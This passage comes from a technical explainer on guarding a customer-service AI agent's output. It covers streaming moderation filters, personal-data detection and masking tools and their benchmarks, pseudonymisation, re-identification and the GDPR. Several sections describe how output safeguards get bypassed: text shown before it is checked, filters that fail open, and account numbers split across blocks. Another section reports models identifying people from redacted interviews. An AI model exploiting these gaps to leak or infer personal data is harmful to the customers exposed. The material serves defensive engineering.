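A forecast can be reasonable and still stop a harmless response. If 12 of the 16 continuations are fully harmful and four are harmless, the fragment scores 0.75, but the model might have been about to write a harmless one. In the shop, "To open the sealed base of your kettle, first" could lead to a dangerous repair or to "contact our repair centre". A filter that waits for more words can tell these apart, but StreamGuard can cut off the harmless answer before anyone can see how it would have ended.

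Kavumba and colleagues tested the timing on 813 unsafe responses. The 8-billion-parameter version stopped 92.6% on time and 2.5% late, and missed 4.9%. "On time" means by the end of the first unsafe sentence, so a customer could have read nearly all of that sentence. In 91% of cases it was the first sentence in the response, so the test provides little evidence about responses that turn harmful halfway through.

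StreamGuard wrongly stopped 4.5% of benign responses in a separate test. Those responses use many of the same words as unsafe requests, so the rate for ordinary customer service is probably lower. Kavumba and colleagues also tried using the worst of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average. This raised on-time stops to 95.1%, but it also raised false positives to 6.8%.

*SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a design that holds text back only a sentence at a time. The software places new text in a buffer that the customer can't see. The filter checks each finished sentence together with everything before it, while the model writes the next one. The customer sees a sentence only after it passes.

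Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying responses at simulated speeds. Checking a sentence took 36 milliseconds. The test sentences averaged only ten tokens, so at 50 tokens a second the first one would appear after about a quarter of a second. At speeds up to 160 tokens a second, the complete response finished 36 milliseconds late, compared with 576 milliseconds if the model paused for every check. Customers wait longer for long sentences, and a list or a block of code may have no obvious place to release text.

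Across five test sets, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe responses within two sentences. It caught about 80% at the first sentence and roughly another 10% at the second, after it had already released the first. The figures don't show whether those released sentences were harmless or were harmful ones that the filter missed. If the filter misses a harmful sentence, holding text until it has been checked doesn't protect the customer.

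SentGuard wrongly stopped 7.4% of safe responses on average and 15.2% on its worst test set. Llama Guard 3, a classifier for complete responses, flagged 59% of safe responses at some point on the test set that Yu and colleagues created, though SentGuard had an advantage on that set because it was trained on data from the same source. Yu and colleagues also compared versions of SentGuard trained with and without partial responses. On an outside test set, training on partial responses raised detection at the first sentence from 54% to 83%, which is good evidence that a streaming filter needs this training.

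The three designs were tested differently, so their scores can't establish which is most accurate. A filter with SentGuard's 7.4% false-alarm rate would interrupt about 74,000 of the 999,000 acceptable responses in the earlier example. The shop could use a two-stage check like Anthropic's and pause the display while a slower classifier examines the flagged text. After a false alarm, the customer would then have a short wait instead of being left with half an answer.

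### Streaming modes in Azure and Bedrock

Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails both hold text by default but let developers display it immediately. Microsoft's *Content streaming* calls this option Asynchronous Filter, and AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* calls it asynchronous mode.

| Mode | When text appears | After the filter finds a violation | Can it mask personal data? |
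|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, default | After its block passes | The service withholds the block and returns an error | No |
| Azure, Asynchronous Filter | Immediately | The stream stops, and the application must remove displayed text | No |
| Bedrock, synchronous (default) | After its block passes | The service blocks or masks the text before release | Yes |
| Bedrock, asynchronous | Immediately | The service blocks later text | No |

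According to Microsoft, Azure's personal-data filter can be set either to flag personal data or to block the entire output. A developer who wants to replace a telephone number and keep the rest of the reply has to write that step separately. Bedrock can mask the number in synchronous mode, but AWS warns that masking doesn't work in asynchronous mode. The service can't replace a number it has already sent.

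In Azure's asynchronous mode, Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending content. At four characters per token, that is about 250 tokens, or five seconds of text at the speed in the earlier example. Microsoft illustrates the delay with a request for the lyrics of "Hey Jude", where the filter's result covers nearly 1,000 characters, from 65 to 1,056. Microsoft warns that its copyright commitment to customers may not cover protected material that the filter flags after display.

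The shop's software must remove flagged text that is already on the screen. Azure sends filter results alongside the text, with a running count of how many characters the filter has fully checked, which the software can use to find and remove the offending part. If the software ignores them, the stream stops but the offending text stays on the screen. AWS says only that Bedrock blocks later text once it identifies a problem, and gives no limit on how much text may appear before then.

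Even the default modes do not guarantee that every response has passed a check. If Azure's filter is down or takes too long, the request still completes without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The only sign is an error message in the field that normally contains the filter's results. A shop that needs every response checked must look for that error and hold any response that has it.

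Software between the shop and the model can remove the protection. MuleSoft, whose gateway manages traffic to AI models, offers a policy that runs Bedrock Guardrails on responses, but the policy doesn't moderate streaming responses. A developer who tests it with streaming off and later turns streaming on for speed would lose the output filter. The shop should test with a reply that the filter is known to block, using the same streaming settings that customers will get.

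### Identifiers split between blocks

Suppose the agent includes another customer's account number in a reply: "The refund went to account 31926819 today." A filter searches each block for eight digits in a row. If the first block ends with "account 3192" and the second begins with "6819 today", neither contains eight digits. Both pass, even in a mode that holds text, and the customer reads the whole number.

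The risk of splitting a number across two blocks grows as blocks get shorter. An eight-digit number is split if a block boundary falls in any of the seven gaps between its digits. With 50-character blocks and a number in a random position, the chance is 7 in 50, or 14%. A 16-digit card number written with three spaces has 18 gaps between characters, so the chance rises to 36%. With 400-character blocks, the chances are about 2% for the eight-digit number and 5% for the card number.

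Bedrock's agents apply a guardrail every 50 characters by default, according to AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026). An interval of three characters would split "Hello" into "Hel" and "lo". A shop that relies on this setting should test whether the guardrail catches account numbers that span two intervals.

Overlapping buffers solve the problem for identifiers of a known length. If the longest identifier has *L* characters, the software keeps the last *L* − 1 characters of each block and adds them to the front of the next. For an eight-digit number it keeps seven:

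1. The first block passes, and the software releases everything up to "accou". It keeps "nt 3192".
2. The next block arrives, and the filter checks "nt 31926819 today".
3. The filter finds all eight digits and masks them before the customer sees any.

The software has to hold back the overlapping text until it has rechecked it. If it had already displayed "3192", the second check would still find the number but could mask only the last four digits. Similarly, a filter that checks the entire response so far, as SentGuard does, has enough context to recognise the number but can't mask digits that have already been displayed.

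For the card number with spaces, the overlap is 18 characters, which adds about a tenth of a second at 50 tokens a second. NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* lists a default block size of 200 and a default context_size of 50. The context_size setting appears to provide this kind of overlap. The stream_first setting is on by default, and its name suggests that text appears before it is checked. A developer who wants to mask personal data should confirm what both settings do before relying on them.

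A fixed overlap works less well for names and addresses, because they have no set length and recognising them may depend on the surrounding words. For these, the shop would do better to hold text until at least the end of the sentence, or hold the whole reply if it is short.

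## Finding and masking personal data

A redaction filter works in four steps. First, the operator lists the types of personal data to keep out of an output. Software then searches the text for spans, which are stretches that appear to match one of those types. The operator sets a threshold for how confident the software must be before it acts on a span. Finally, the software removes or replaces each span that meets that threshold.

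The software ignores any type of data that isn't on its list, so the shop has to choose the types carefully. The shop's list would include names, home addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, and card and bank account numbers. The shop also has to decide whose data to mask. Its own telephone number belongs in a reply, and Ms Okafor may see her own address but not another customer's. A filter can detect an address but not whose it is, so the shop's software has to supply that information, perhaps by exempting the details in the record of the customer who is writing. Some facts, such as a purchase that hints at an illness, are sensitive only in context and match no type on the list.

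### Patterns and checksums

The simplest detector is a pattern rule, which describes the shape of an identifier. A rule for email addresses might look for letters or digits, an @ sign and a domain name. Pattern rules are fast, and a developer can explain every match. However, unrelated things can share a shape, so sixteen digits may be a card number or a parcel tracking number.

Many identifiers contain a check digit that helps to separate the two. Card numbers use the Luhn check, which was originally a way to catch typing errors. Here it is on 5555 5555 5555 4444, a well-known test number for payment systems:

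1. Leave the last digit alone and, moving left, double every second digit. This doubles six of the 5s and two of the 4s.
2. If a doubled digit is above 9, subtract 9. Each 5 becomes 10 and then 1, and each 4 becomes 8. These eight digits add up to 6 × 1 + 2 × 8 = 22.
3. Add the eight digits that were left alone: 6 × 5 + 2 × 4 = 38.
4. The total is 22 + 38 = 60. It is a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

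Changing any single digit of a valid card number makes it fail the Luhn check. A random string of digits passes one time in ten. If the shop's replies contained 1,000 random 16-digit tracking numbers, a pattern that matches any 16 digits would flag all of them. Adding the Luhn check would reduce that to about 100.

Passing the check doesn't show that the card exists, and some filters skip test numbers on purpose. Microsoft's *Credit card number*, which documents the card rule in its Purview data-protection service, states that the rule does not flag reserved numbers, such as those banks use for testing. A team that tried such a filter with a test number would see no flag and might wrongly conclude that the filter was broken.

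A failed checksum is also inconclusive, because if a customer mistypes one digit of a real card number, the other 15 are still sensitive. PDF Tools, a software company, lets developers choose between a strict mode, which discards a match that fails its checksum, and a relaxed mode, which keeps the match but lowers its confidence score by 0.30. It recommends the relaxed mode when missing an identifier does more harm than a few false alarms.

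Identifiers without a check digit need other evidence, such as nearby words. Microsoft's *Example 6* is a tutorial for Presidio, its free software for finding and masking personal data. The tutorial builds a rule for US postal codes, which are usually five digits. Because many other numbers also have five digits, each match gets a score of only 0.01. If the word "zip" appears nearby, the score rises to 0.4. The clue can also come from outside the text, for example from the name of a database column. This would help the shop check the result of `lookup_customer`, because the software can pass the record's field names to the filter.

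The scores make no difference until the developer sets a threshold. According to Microsoft, the default threshold in Presidio's analyser is 0, so the analyser returns even matches that score 0.01. A shop that installed this rule and kept the default would mask every five-digit number in its replies.

Rules can work very well for identifiers with a strict format. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes a system that combines rules with a trained model. On the PII-Bench benchmark, its rules had F1 scores of 100% for email addresses, 95.5% for bank cards and 88% for Russian taxpayer numbers.

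### Names, addresses and combined tools

Names don't have a fixed format. A named-entity recogniser finds them with a model trained on texts in which annotators have marked the names of people, places and organisations. The model uses the surrounding words, so it can treat "Jordan" as a person in "Jordan emailed me" and as a country in "a flight to Jordan". But it can fail on text unlike its training data.

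Presidio combines both methods. According to Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio*, it finds card numbers with a pattern and a checksum, US bank account numbers with a pattern and context words, and names with custom logic and context. The entry for locations covers places such as cities, countries and mountains, but no entry covers street addresses, so Presidio might mask Ms Okafor's town and leave her street and house number. The shop's order numbers have no entry either. Developers can add recognisers for street addresses and order numbers.

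Two recognisers sometimes mark overlapping text. In "I'm George Washington Square Park", one may mark "George Washington" as a person and another may mark "Washington Square Park" as a place. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* explains that the software then masks both and returns "I'm `<PERSON><LOCATION>`." If one span is entirely inside another, Presidio masks the longer one even when its confidence score is lower. This reduces the risk of leaving part of a name visible, but a low-confidence match on a long phrase can hide harmless words.

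The overview page for Microsoft's *Presidio* warns that automated detection is not guaranteed to find all sensitive information and that users need additional protections.

### How OpenAI's Privacy Filter labels text

OpenAI released Privacy Filter in April 2026. Developers can download the model and run it on a laptop, so they can mask personal data in a text before it leaves their machines. The *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the model's design and test results.

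The model detects eight categories: names, addresses, email addresses, telephone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. Most of these count only if they belong to or identify a private person. For example, the model should mask a date of birth but not the date of a public holiday.

OpenAI built Privacy Filter from a language model similar to gpt-oss, replacing the part that predicts the next token with one that labels tokens. It also let each token's label depend on the words after it as well as those before. Privacy Filter processes the text once and gives every token a score for each of 33 classes. Each of the eight categories has four classes, for a token at the beginning of a span, inside it, at its end, or forming a span alone. The remaining class is for tokens outside any span. If each word were one token, the correct labels for "9 Mill Lane"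 would be beginning, inside and end of an address.

Choosing the best label for each token separately can produce nonsense. Take these invented scores:

| Token | Address label | Score | Score for "outside" |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 9 | Beginning | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Mill | Inside | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Lane | End | 1.2 | 0.4 |

Choosing the highest-scoring label for each token gives "beginning, outside, end", which is impossible because an address that has begun must continue or end at the next token. Privacy Filter uses Viterbi decoding, which finds the permitted sequence with the highest total score. Of the two main candidates here, the full address scores 1.0 + 0.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 and "outside" three times scores 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.9, so the filter masks the whole address.

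Developers can shift the balance between recall and precision with six settings that add to or subtract from the score of each step between labels. Suppose the shop adds 0.5 whenever the sequence stays outside a span from one token to the next. The "outside" sequence has two such steps, so its total rises to 2.9 and the filter leaves the address visible. Favouring the start and continuation of spans raises recall, but the filter also masks more harmless text. Adding a category, such as order numbers, requires further training.

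### Benchmark results and harder cases

On PII-Masking-300k, a collection of artificial texts in six languages, Privacy Filter had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0%, counted by token. OpenAI also had another model, GPT-5.4, review spans that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled. GPT-5.4 judged that about 10,000 of these should have been labelled, and OpenAI left them out of the count, which raised precision to 96.8%. People checked 100 of the decisions and agreed with all of them. OpenAI tried the same review on spans that the filter had missed, but people agreed with GPT-5.4 only 85% of the time, so OpenAI made no corrections there and recall barely changed.

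OpenAI then tested how much the filter depends on clues. It generated short English examples in which the same kind of value had a clue before it ("This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571"), a clue after it, or no clue.

| Category | Recall, clue before | Recall, clue after | Recall, no clue |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Email address | 100% | 97% | 96% |
| Name | 99% | 96% | 89% |
| Account number | 100% | 92% | 80% |
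| Web address | 94% | 87% | 84% |
| Telephone number | 92% | 57% | 32% |
| Date | 89% | 50% | 22% |
| Secret | 71% | 42% | 36% |
| Address | 41% | 37% | 21% |
| Overall | 86% | 71% | 58% |

The filter recognises email addresses without contextual clues, but it misses most telephone numbers and dates that lack them. Some of these misses are reasonable, because a date on its own could refer to anything, and masking every date would spoil many harmless texts. It is more worrying that the filter misses more than half of postal addresses even when the preceding words indicate that an address will follow.

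The clue-before figure is also uncertain. Another table in the card gives 95.6% recall for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples, and OpenAI does not explain the difference.

An agent can easily produce text without clues. If a customer asks "What number do you have for me?", the whole reply may be "442 222 47571". The shop could give the filter both the question and the reply, and mask only the reply. OpenAI didn't test clues in an earlier message, but the table suggests they would help, especially with telephone numbers.

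Unusual formatting also lowers recall. The filter caught 63% of values with extra spaces inside them and 67% of those with digits written as words ("two six eight"). When the examples spelled out letters in the phonetic alphabet, recall was 69% and precision fell to 27%, partly because words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar" look like names. A voice assistant that reads a telephone number aloud could well write the digits as words, so the shop should check the number before its software converts it to speech.

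How well Privacy Filter finds secrets depends on the kind of text. On CredData, a collection of program code, it caught 96.5% of the tokens in passwords, keys and other credentials. Its precision was 75%, so one flagged token in four was not part of a labelled secret. In the short English examples, it caught only 71% of secrets after a clue and 36% without one. Code often has a field name such as "password" beside the value, which may explain part of the difference. The figure for code is therefore a poor guide for a shop that wants to keep passwords out of its agent's emails.

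### Clues that are far from the value

A writer may define a code word early in a text and use it much later. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer says that "marigold" will mean their electricity account number. After much unrelated conversation, the customer writes "As mentioned earlier, 'marigold' is 7281-0543-98217." Nothing near the number identifies it as an account number. OpenAI found that recall falls as the distance between the definition and the value grows, and suggests that the training data probably contained too few examples of this kind.

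The model's design suggests another limit, though this is an inference that the card doesn't state. Privacy Filter has eight layers, and in each layer a token can take in information from at most 128 tokens on either side. Information from further away has to move through several layers, so it can travel at most 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens, or perhaps 750 words. If the definition is further away than that, it can't affect the scores for the number.

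More training data could improve results within that range but not beyond it. The model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but this only means it can process them without splitting them. For long conversations, the shop could repeat the definition next to the value before running the filter, if its software can find the definition.

### Results on other people's data

A filter's recall can fall sharply on text from another source. In *PRvL*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) trained several language models to rewrite texts with the personal data masked, and compared them with BERT-NER, which only labels words. BERT-NER and versions of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-Q1 had recall of 96% to 98% on test texts from the collection used for training, but 69% to 74% on an outside English dataset. GPT-4 was given examples of masked text with each request, and its recall fell from 90% to 78%.

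When a model rewrites text, it can also change parts that it should leave alone. Garza and colleagues give the example of "Thank you for your interest", which became "Thank you for your interest, `<NAME>`!" A filter that labels tokens can mask the wrong words, but it can't add new ones. Rewriting is slower too. GPT-4 took almost eight seconds to produce 150 tokens, which is a long wait for a short customer reply.

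Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, compared Privacy Filter with four other tools on data from several sources. The tools were Presidio with its default settings; GLiNER, a model that searches for whatever types a developer names in words; GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model; and XLM-RoBERTa, an older multilingual model trained as a named-entity recogniser. Current general-purpose models might do better than GPT-4o. The table gives F1 scores for English texts. It leaves out XLM-RoBERTa, which came last on the five of these datasets where Uppala tested it.

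| Type of text | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GLiNER | GPT-4o |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PII-Masking-300k | 85.5% | 43.1% | 57.7% | 54.3% |
| Nemotron, general personal data | 55.9% | 43.8% | 53.8% | 47.8% |
| Customer support | 59.6% | 43.0% | 34.9% | 42.0% |
| Finance | 55.4% | 38.8% | 50.2% | 57.6% |
| Medical questions | 46.4% | 27.3% | 49.8% | 70.2% |
| Legal questions | 45.3% | 28.5% | 50.2% | 58.7% |

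Privacy Filter did better than Presidio on all six, but it scored much lower on every other dataset than on PII-Masking-300k. On customer support, which is closest to the shop's own work, Privacy Filter's F1 was 97.5% for email addresses and 92% for telephone numbers, but 39% for names and 30% for addresses. It might be sensible for the shop to use pattern rules for fixed-format identifiers and a model for names. It would need to test addresses separately, because results for them were poor both here and in OpenAI's tests.

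These scores are lower partly because Uppala counted a span as correct only if its start and end exactly matched the label's. If the filter masks "Okafor" and the label covers "Ms Okafor", the result counts as both a miss and a false alarm, although nothing sensitive remains. Almost all of the personal data in these tests is artificial, so the scores don't show how the tools would perform on real customer records.

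Privacy Filter performs worse in languages other than English. In OpenAI's short examples with a clue before the value, recall was 95.6% for English but between 71% and 82% for the 11 other languages. Uppala found much lower F1 scores for names in MultiCoNER, a collection of general text: 40% for English, 4% for Farsi and 3% for Ukrainian. General text often names public figures, and Privacy Filter is designed to leave some public names visible, so these scores probably understate how well it finds private names. But that doesn't explain the gap between English and Ukrainian.

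Further training on similar text can recover much of the loss. OpenAI tried this on SPY, a set of artificial legal questions and medical consultations. At first, Privacy Filter had a recall of 79.5% and a precision of 41.4%. Training it on a tenth of SPY's training texts raised both to about 96%. Part of the improvement came from learning SPY's policy, which counts only the details of the person asking the question. Before this training, each time the filter correctly found somebody else's name, it counted as a mistake and lowered precision. The shop has its own policy about whose data to mask, so it could benefit in the same way.

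Other models may gain less from SPY. Uppala trained XLM-RoBERTa on all of SPY's available medical texts, but its F1 was only 47.7%. On French, German and Spanish customer-support texts, the same model overtook an untrained Privacy Filter after 100 labelled examples. The comparison favours XLM-RoBERTa, because Uppala accepted any overlap with the right span for that model but required an exact match from Privacy Filter. Even so, the shop could try labelling a few hundred of its own replies with little effort.

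### The chance of a leak in a whole document

A recall of 98% sounds high, but one missed item can be enough to expose someone. Suppose a filter catches each item with probability *r*, and its misses are independent. For a text with *n* items:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − *rⁿ*

With *r* = 0.98 and *n* = 20, this is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, so about one text in three would still contain something the filter should have masked.

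| Recall per item | 5 items | 20 items | 50 items |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 99.8% | 1% | 4% | 10% |
| 98% | 10% | 33% | 64% |
| 86% | 53% | 95% | More than 99% |

A filter that catches 98% of personal data items is fairly safe for a short reply containing one or two, but not for a full case history. To bring the risk of missing at least one of 20 items down to 1%, the filter would need to catch about 99.95% of items.

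This calculation is only an illustration, because the 98% that OpenAI reports is recall by token, not by item. If a filter misses two of the 100 tokens in 20 five-token addresses, its token recall is 98%, but it may have left part of one address visible or parts of two. The calculation also doesn't account for differences in harm, since a missed surname may reveal much more than a missed "Road".

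Misses are also unlikely to be independent. If a filter doesn't recognise an unusual surname, it will probably miss it every time it appears in the text. Misses then concentrate in fewer texts, each of which leaks more. If every text contains 20 items, a filter with 98% recall per item could miss all 20 in 2% of texts and none in the rest, or miss one item in each of 40% of texts. The average recall is the same in both cases, so it can't show how many customers would be exposed.

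The shop can measure this by labeling the personal data in a few hundred real case histories, running the filter, and counting the histories in which any item remains readable. It should also check which customers' data the filter missed, because OpenAI warns that the filter is more likely to miss names that are rare in its training data. An average over all customers could hide a much higher risk for people with such names.

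### Over-redaction and the operating point

Masking too much also causes problems. OpenAI's announcement of Privacy Filter includes an example email that gives a product's launch date and a project file number. The filter masks both, although neither seems to fit OpenAI's definitions of a private date or an account number. Anyone who received the masked email would have to ask when the launch was. Similarly, if the shop's filter masked delivery dates and order numbers, customers would receive replies without the information they needed.

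Uppala's results suggest that this would happen often. On the English customer-support texts, Privacy Filter had a recall of 84% and a precision of 46%, so more than half of the spans it masked did not match a label. Uppala reports such results as false-positive rates of 40–55%, but the figures are closer to one minus precision, and requiring exact matches inflates them.

Some developers respond to false alarms by turning detectors off. Equalify, a tool for university course materials, runs Presidio without its recognisers for names, dates and places, because they often mistook technical terms, company names and job titles for personal data. It keeps only the recognisers that match patterns, such as those for email addresses and card numbers. This prevents most of the false alarms, but the tool no longer masks names.

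The shop can set a different threshold for each type of data and each channel. In logs, it can use a low threshold, since an engineer looking for a software fault seldom needs a customer's name and an unnecessary mask does little harm. In a reply to a customer, it may want to mask account numbers at low confidence but require higher confidence for names and dates. To choose the thresholds, the shop could run the filter on a labelled sample at several settings and record, for each type, how many items the filter missed and how many acceptable replies it made less useful.

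For medical, legal and financial text, OpenAI recommends keeping human review available, because missing personal data and masking other text by mistake can both cause harm. A reviewer could check only the spans close to the threshold, but would then miss personal data that the filter never marked.

### What to put in place of the data

After the software has found a span, it can treat it in several ways. These are some of Presidio's options, plus a numbered label, applied to the telephone number 020 7946 0018:

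| Method | Result | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Replace with the type (default) | `<PHONE_NUMBER>` | That the text contained a telephone number |
| Remove | Nothing | Only the surrounding text |
| Mask some characters | `020 7946 ****` | The other digits |
| Hash | A long code computed from the number | Whether two codes came from the same number, if the method is the same each time |
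| Encrypt | Scrambled text | The number, for anyone with the key |
| Numbered label | `PHONE_1` | Which mentions refer to the same number |

When only some characters are masked, the right ones to hide depend on the type of data. An example in Microsoft's documentation hides the last four digits of a nine-digit telephone number, whereas card numbers are usually masked so that only the last four digits are visible. Applying the telephone setting to a 16-digit card number could leave the first 12 digits visible.

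Replacing every name with the same label can make a text useless. A support worker who reads "`<PERSON>` says that `<PERSON>` sent the kettle to `<PERSON>`" cannot tell who sent the kettle to whom. Numbered labels such as `PERSON_1` and `PERSON_2` solve this by giving each person their own label throughout the text. This is a form of pseudonymisation, in which software replaces the original data with substitutes and keeps a separate record linking the two.

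Pseudonyms can also let an agent use data that its model never receives. When `lookup_customer` returns a record, the shop's software could replace Ms Okafor's email address with `EMAIL_1` before the model reads it. The model then calls `send_email` with `EMAIL_1` as the recipient, and the software restores the real address just before sending the message. If the filter had masked the address instead, the email would not arrive. The software should restore the address only in the recipient field, and only for the customer whose case is open. Otherwise the model could include `EMAIL_1` in a message to someone else, and the software would reveal Ms Okafor's address to that person.

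The key that links labels to people is also sensitive. Microsoft points out in a description of the method that anyone who keeps this key can restore the original data. The shop should store it apart from the masked text, limit who can read it, and delete it when it is no longer needed for any open case. Deleting the key doesn't make the text anonymous, because the remaining details may still identify someone.

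## What remains exposed after redaction

Even if the shop's redaction filter masks every item on its list, a reader could still learn something about Ms Okafor that she wants kept private. The list may be wrong for the recipient, the remaining words may identify her, or the same data may have left through a channel that the filter doesn't check. A more accurate detector would not fix any of these problems.

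### When the recipient decides what is private

Ms Okafor's home address belongs on the label that the shop gives its courier, but not in a reply to another customer.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out a theory of such cases, called contextual integrity, in a 2004 law review article. On this view, a disclosure respects privacy if it follows the norms of the setting in which the person gave the information. Whether it does depends on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which it is shared. The courier receives the address to deliver a kettle. If the courier sold the address to an advertiser, the information would be the same, but the recipient and the terms would have changed, and the sale would break the norm.

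*REDACTIONBENCH* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a test for redaction filters based on this theory. It has 200 documents in 11 categories, including medical notes, tax forms, emails and server logs. About half come from real documents, and the rest are synthetic. Annotators marked each sensitive item as mandatory or contextual. A mandatory item, such as a secret key for a computer system, is unsafe to share with anyone. Whether a contextual item needs masking depends on facts outside the document. RedactionBench is separate from RedacBench, a benchmark that Jeon, Kim and Shin presented at the ICLR conference in 2026.

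The benchmark's measure, the R-Score, is a fraction, and each item can add to the top, the bottom or both:

- A mandatory item adds 1 to the bottom. It also adds to the top the share of its characters that the filter masked.
- A contextual item adds nothing if the filter masks all of it or none of it. If the filter masks only part, the share left visible goes on the bottom as a penalty.
- A masked stretch of harmless text adds 1 to the bottom, or 2 if the filter masks everything between two marked items.

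For example, the agent might draft "Account 31926819, password Tq7vLm2x, parcel sent to Hastings by courier." The account number and password are mandatory redactions, and the town is a contextual one.

| Text | What the filter masks | Added to top | Added to bottom |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 31926819 | All of it | 1 | 1 |
| Tq7vLm2x | 4 of 8 characters | 0.5 | 1 |
| Hastings | 4 of 8 characters | 0 | 0.5 |
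| courier | All of it, although it is harmless | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The R-Score is 1.5 ÷ 3.5, or about 0.43. If the filter had masked the whole town, the score would be 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.50, the same as if it had left the town alone. The score therefore penalises partial masking of contextual items but doesn't measure whether they should have been masked, so a filter could get a perfect score while hiding every delivery address from the courier.

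Brynjólfsson and colleagues tested 35 model entries. Claude Opus 4.6, which edited the documents with its file-editing tools, had the highest average score at 0.71. OpenAI's much smaller Privacy Filter scored 0.58. They also compared the models with people on 48 of the documents, where GPT-5.4 scored 0.81, pooled human judgement 0.77, and Privacy Filter 0.64.

The human figure comes from a majority vote on each character, with ties left unmasked. The volunteers were not privacy experts, and they lost points mainly by masking too much or imprecisely. GPT-5.4's lead of 0.04 on 48 documents is weak evidence that it redacts better than people, and no evidence that it better understands who should receive what information.

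### Why one recall target is not enough

The 85 people in the study agreed fairly well about mandatory items and masked 89.4% of them, but they masked only 47.7% of contextual items. Some participants masked nearly all the contextual items and others masked hardly any, so the average doesn't describe a shared policy.

This makes it hard to set a single recall target, because recall depends on which items should be caught. The study's comparison of participants covered 590 mandatory items and 1,928 contextual ones. A filter that masked every mandatory item and no contextual ones would have a recall of 100% if only mandatory items counted, but 23% (590 ÷ 2,518) if both kinds counted.

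The shop could set a high recall target for data that should never appear in any message, such as passwords and full card numbers. For everything else, it needs a written rule for each recipient. The courier may receive an address, for instance, but another customer may not. The shop can then test how often its software follows these rules, which is a clearer test than whether it finds "personal data".

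Brynjólfsson and colleagues also assume that readers can't combine a redacted document with outside sources, but anyone with a web browser can.

### Identifying a person whose name is masked

Suppose the shop's filter masks the customer's name in this invented case summary:

> `<PERSON>` is head teacher of a primary school in Aldermouth. She needs a replacement kettle before the school's centenary on 14 May.

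Aldermouth has four primary schools, so the job and the town narrow the customer down to four people. Only one of the schools has its centenary on 14 May, and the head teacher's name is on its website. A stranger could identify the customer in a few minutes without any special skill.

Facts like these are quasi-identifiers, which may identify someone in combination but not alone. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that postal code, gender and date of birth together are enough to identify between 63% and 87% of people in the United States. A redaction filter can easily mask a date of birth, but a filter designed to spare public dates may leave the date of a school's centenary visible because it is a public event.

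Language models can now identify many people from text even after their names are removed. In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 interviews from public information about real people, removed every personal name, and asked models to identify the person being interviewed. The best five of 15 set-ups named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of interviews.

Further masking gave limited protection. Wen and Li masked the remaining named entities, such as organisations and places, in a sample of interviews that models could identify. At least one model still named the right person in 85.3% of the sample. Any single model would have done worse, but the figure matters to a company that doesn't know which model a stranger might use. Replacing the revealing details with plausible false ones halved the models' average accuracy.

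These rates are probably much higher than they would be for the shop's customers, because everyone in the test had volunteered for a public question-and-answer session on Reddit and linked to a web page about themselves. Wen and Li also looked for matches in 1,250 real, anonymised interviews released by Anthropic and verified only 43, or 3.4%. They had no list of correct answers, so they may have missed some. Even so, the gap between 3.4% and 48% suggests that the risk depends heavily on how much a person has put online, and so is much higher for a head teacher than for someone with no public role.

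An output filter can also miss an identification that a model has made. Wen and Li instructed the models to protect privacy, which reduced identification accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the model had already found it during its search, and 58% still described the details that set the person apart. A filter that looks for names would let those responses through.

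### Facts that a reader can work out

A reader may also learn something private about a person without finding out who they are. "She collected her pension before coming to the shop" reveals an approximate age without containing a number. Oh and colleagues measured this kind of leak in 675 documents, some of them court judgments and the rest synthetic online posts. They recorded up to 15 types of fact about each person mentioned, including age, nationality and occupation, then had a model infer as many as it could from redacted versions of the documents.

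Their main measure is the share of these facts that the redaction protects:

protection = 1 − (facts still inferable after redaction ÷ facts inferable before)

Masking most of the marked personal data can still leave much of the information recoverable. In the worst case, more than 90% of the marked data was masked, but protection was only 33%, meaning the model could still recover about two thirds of the facts. Some of these facts are less harmful than others, since the measure counts a person's sex, which a single "she" can reveal.

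Oh and colleagues also found that methods designed to protect one main person left others in the same document more exposed. Suppose Ms Okafor's complaint mentions the neighbour who took in her parcel. A reader can infer eight facts about Ms Okafor and two about the neighbour from the original text. After redaction, a reader can still infer two facts about Ms Okafor and both facts about the neighbour. Across all ten facts, protection is 1 − 4 ÷ 10, or 60%. Averaging the two people's rates (75% and 0%) gives 37.5%, which better reflects the neighbour's lack of protection. The shop should therefore check results for each person, including people who are not its customers.

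### Pseudonymised and anonymous data under the GDPR

Under the GDPR, a text can be personal data even if it contains no name, because the definition covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Redacted text is therefore still personal data if the person can be identified without the name.

Pseudonymised text remains personal data for the shop, so the shop still needs a lawful reason to use it and must keep it secure. An example is a case history in which `PERSON_1` replaces Ms Okafor's name and the shop keeps the key.

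Anonymous data falls outside the GDPR, but the standard for anonymity is much higher. The person must not be identifiable by any means that someone is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The summary about the head teacher fails this test because a web search is a cheap and obvious way to identify her.

The test depends on available technology, so its result can change even if the text doesn't. A model may now take a few minutes to trace a case history that would once have taken an investigator a week. The shop should be cautious about calling its old redacted records anonymous, especially if it plans to publish them or keep them indefinitely.

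### Clean answers and leaks elsewhere

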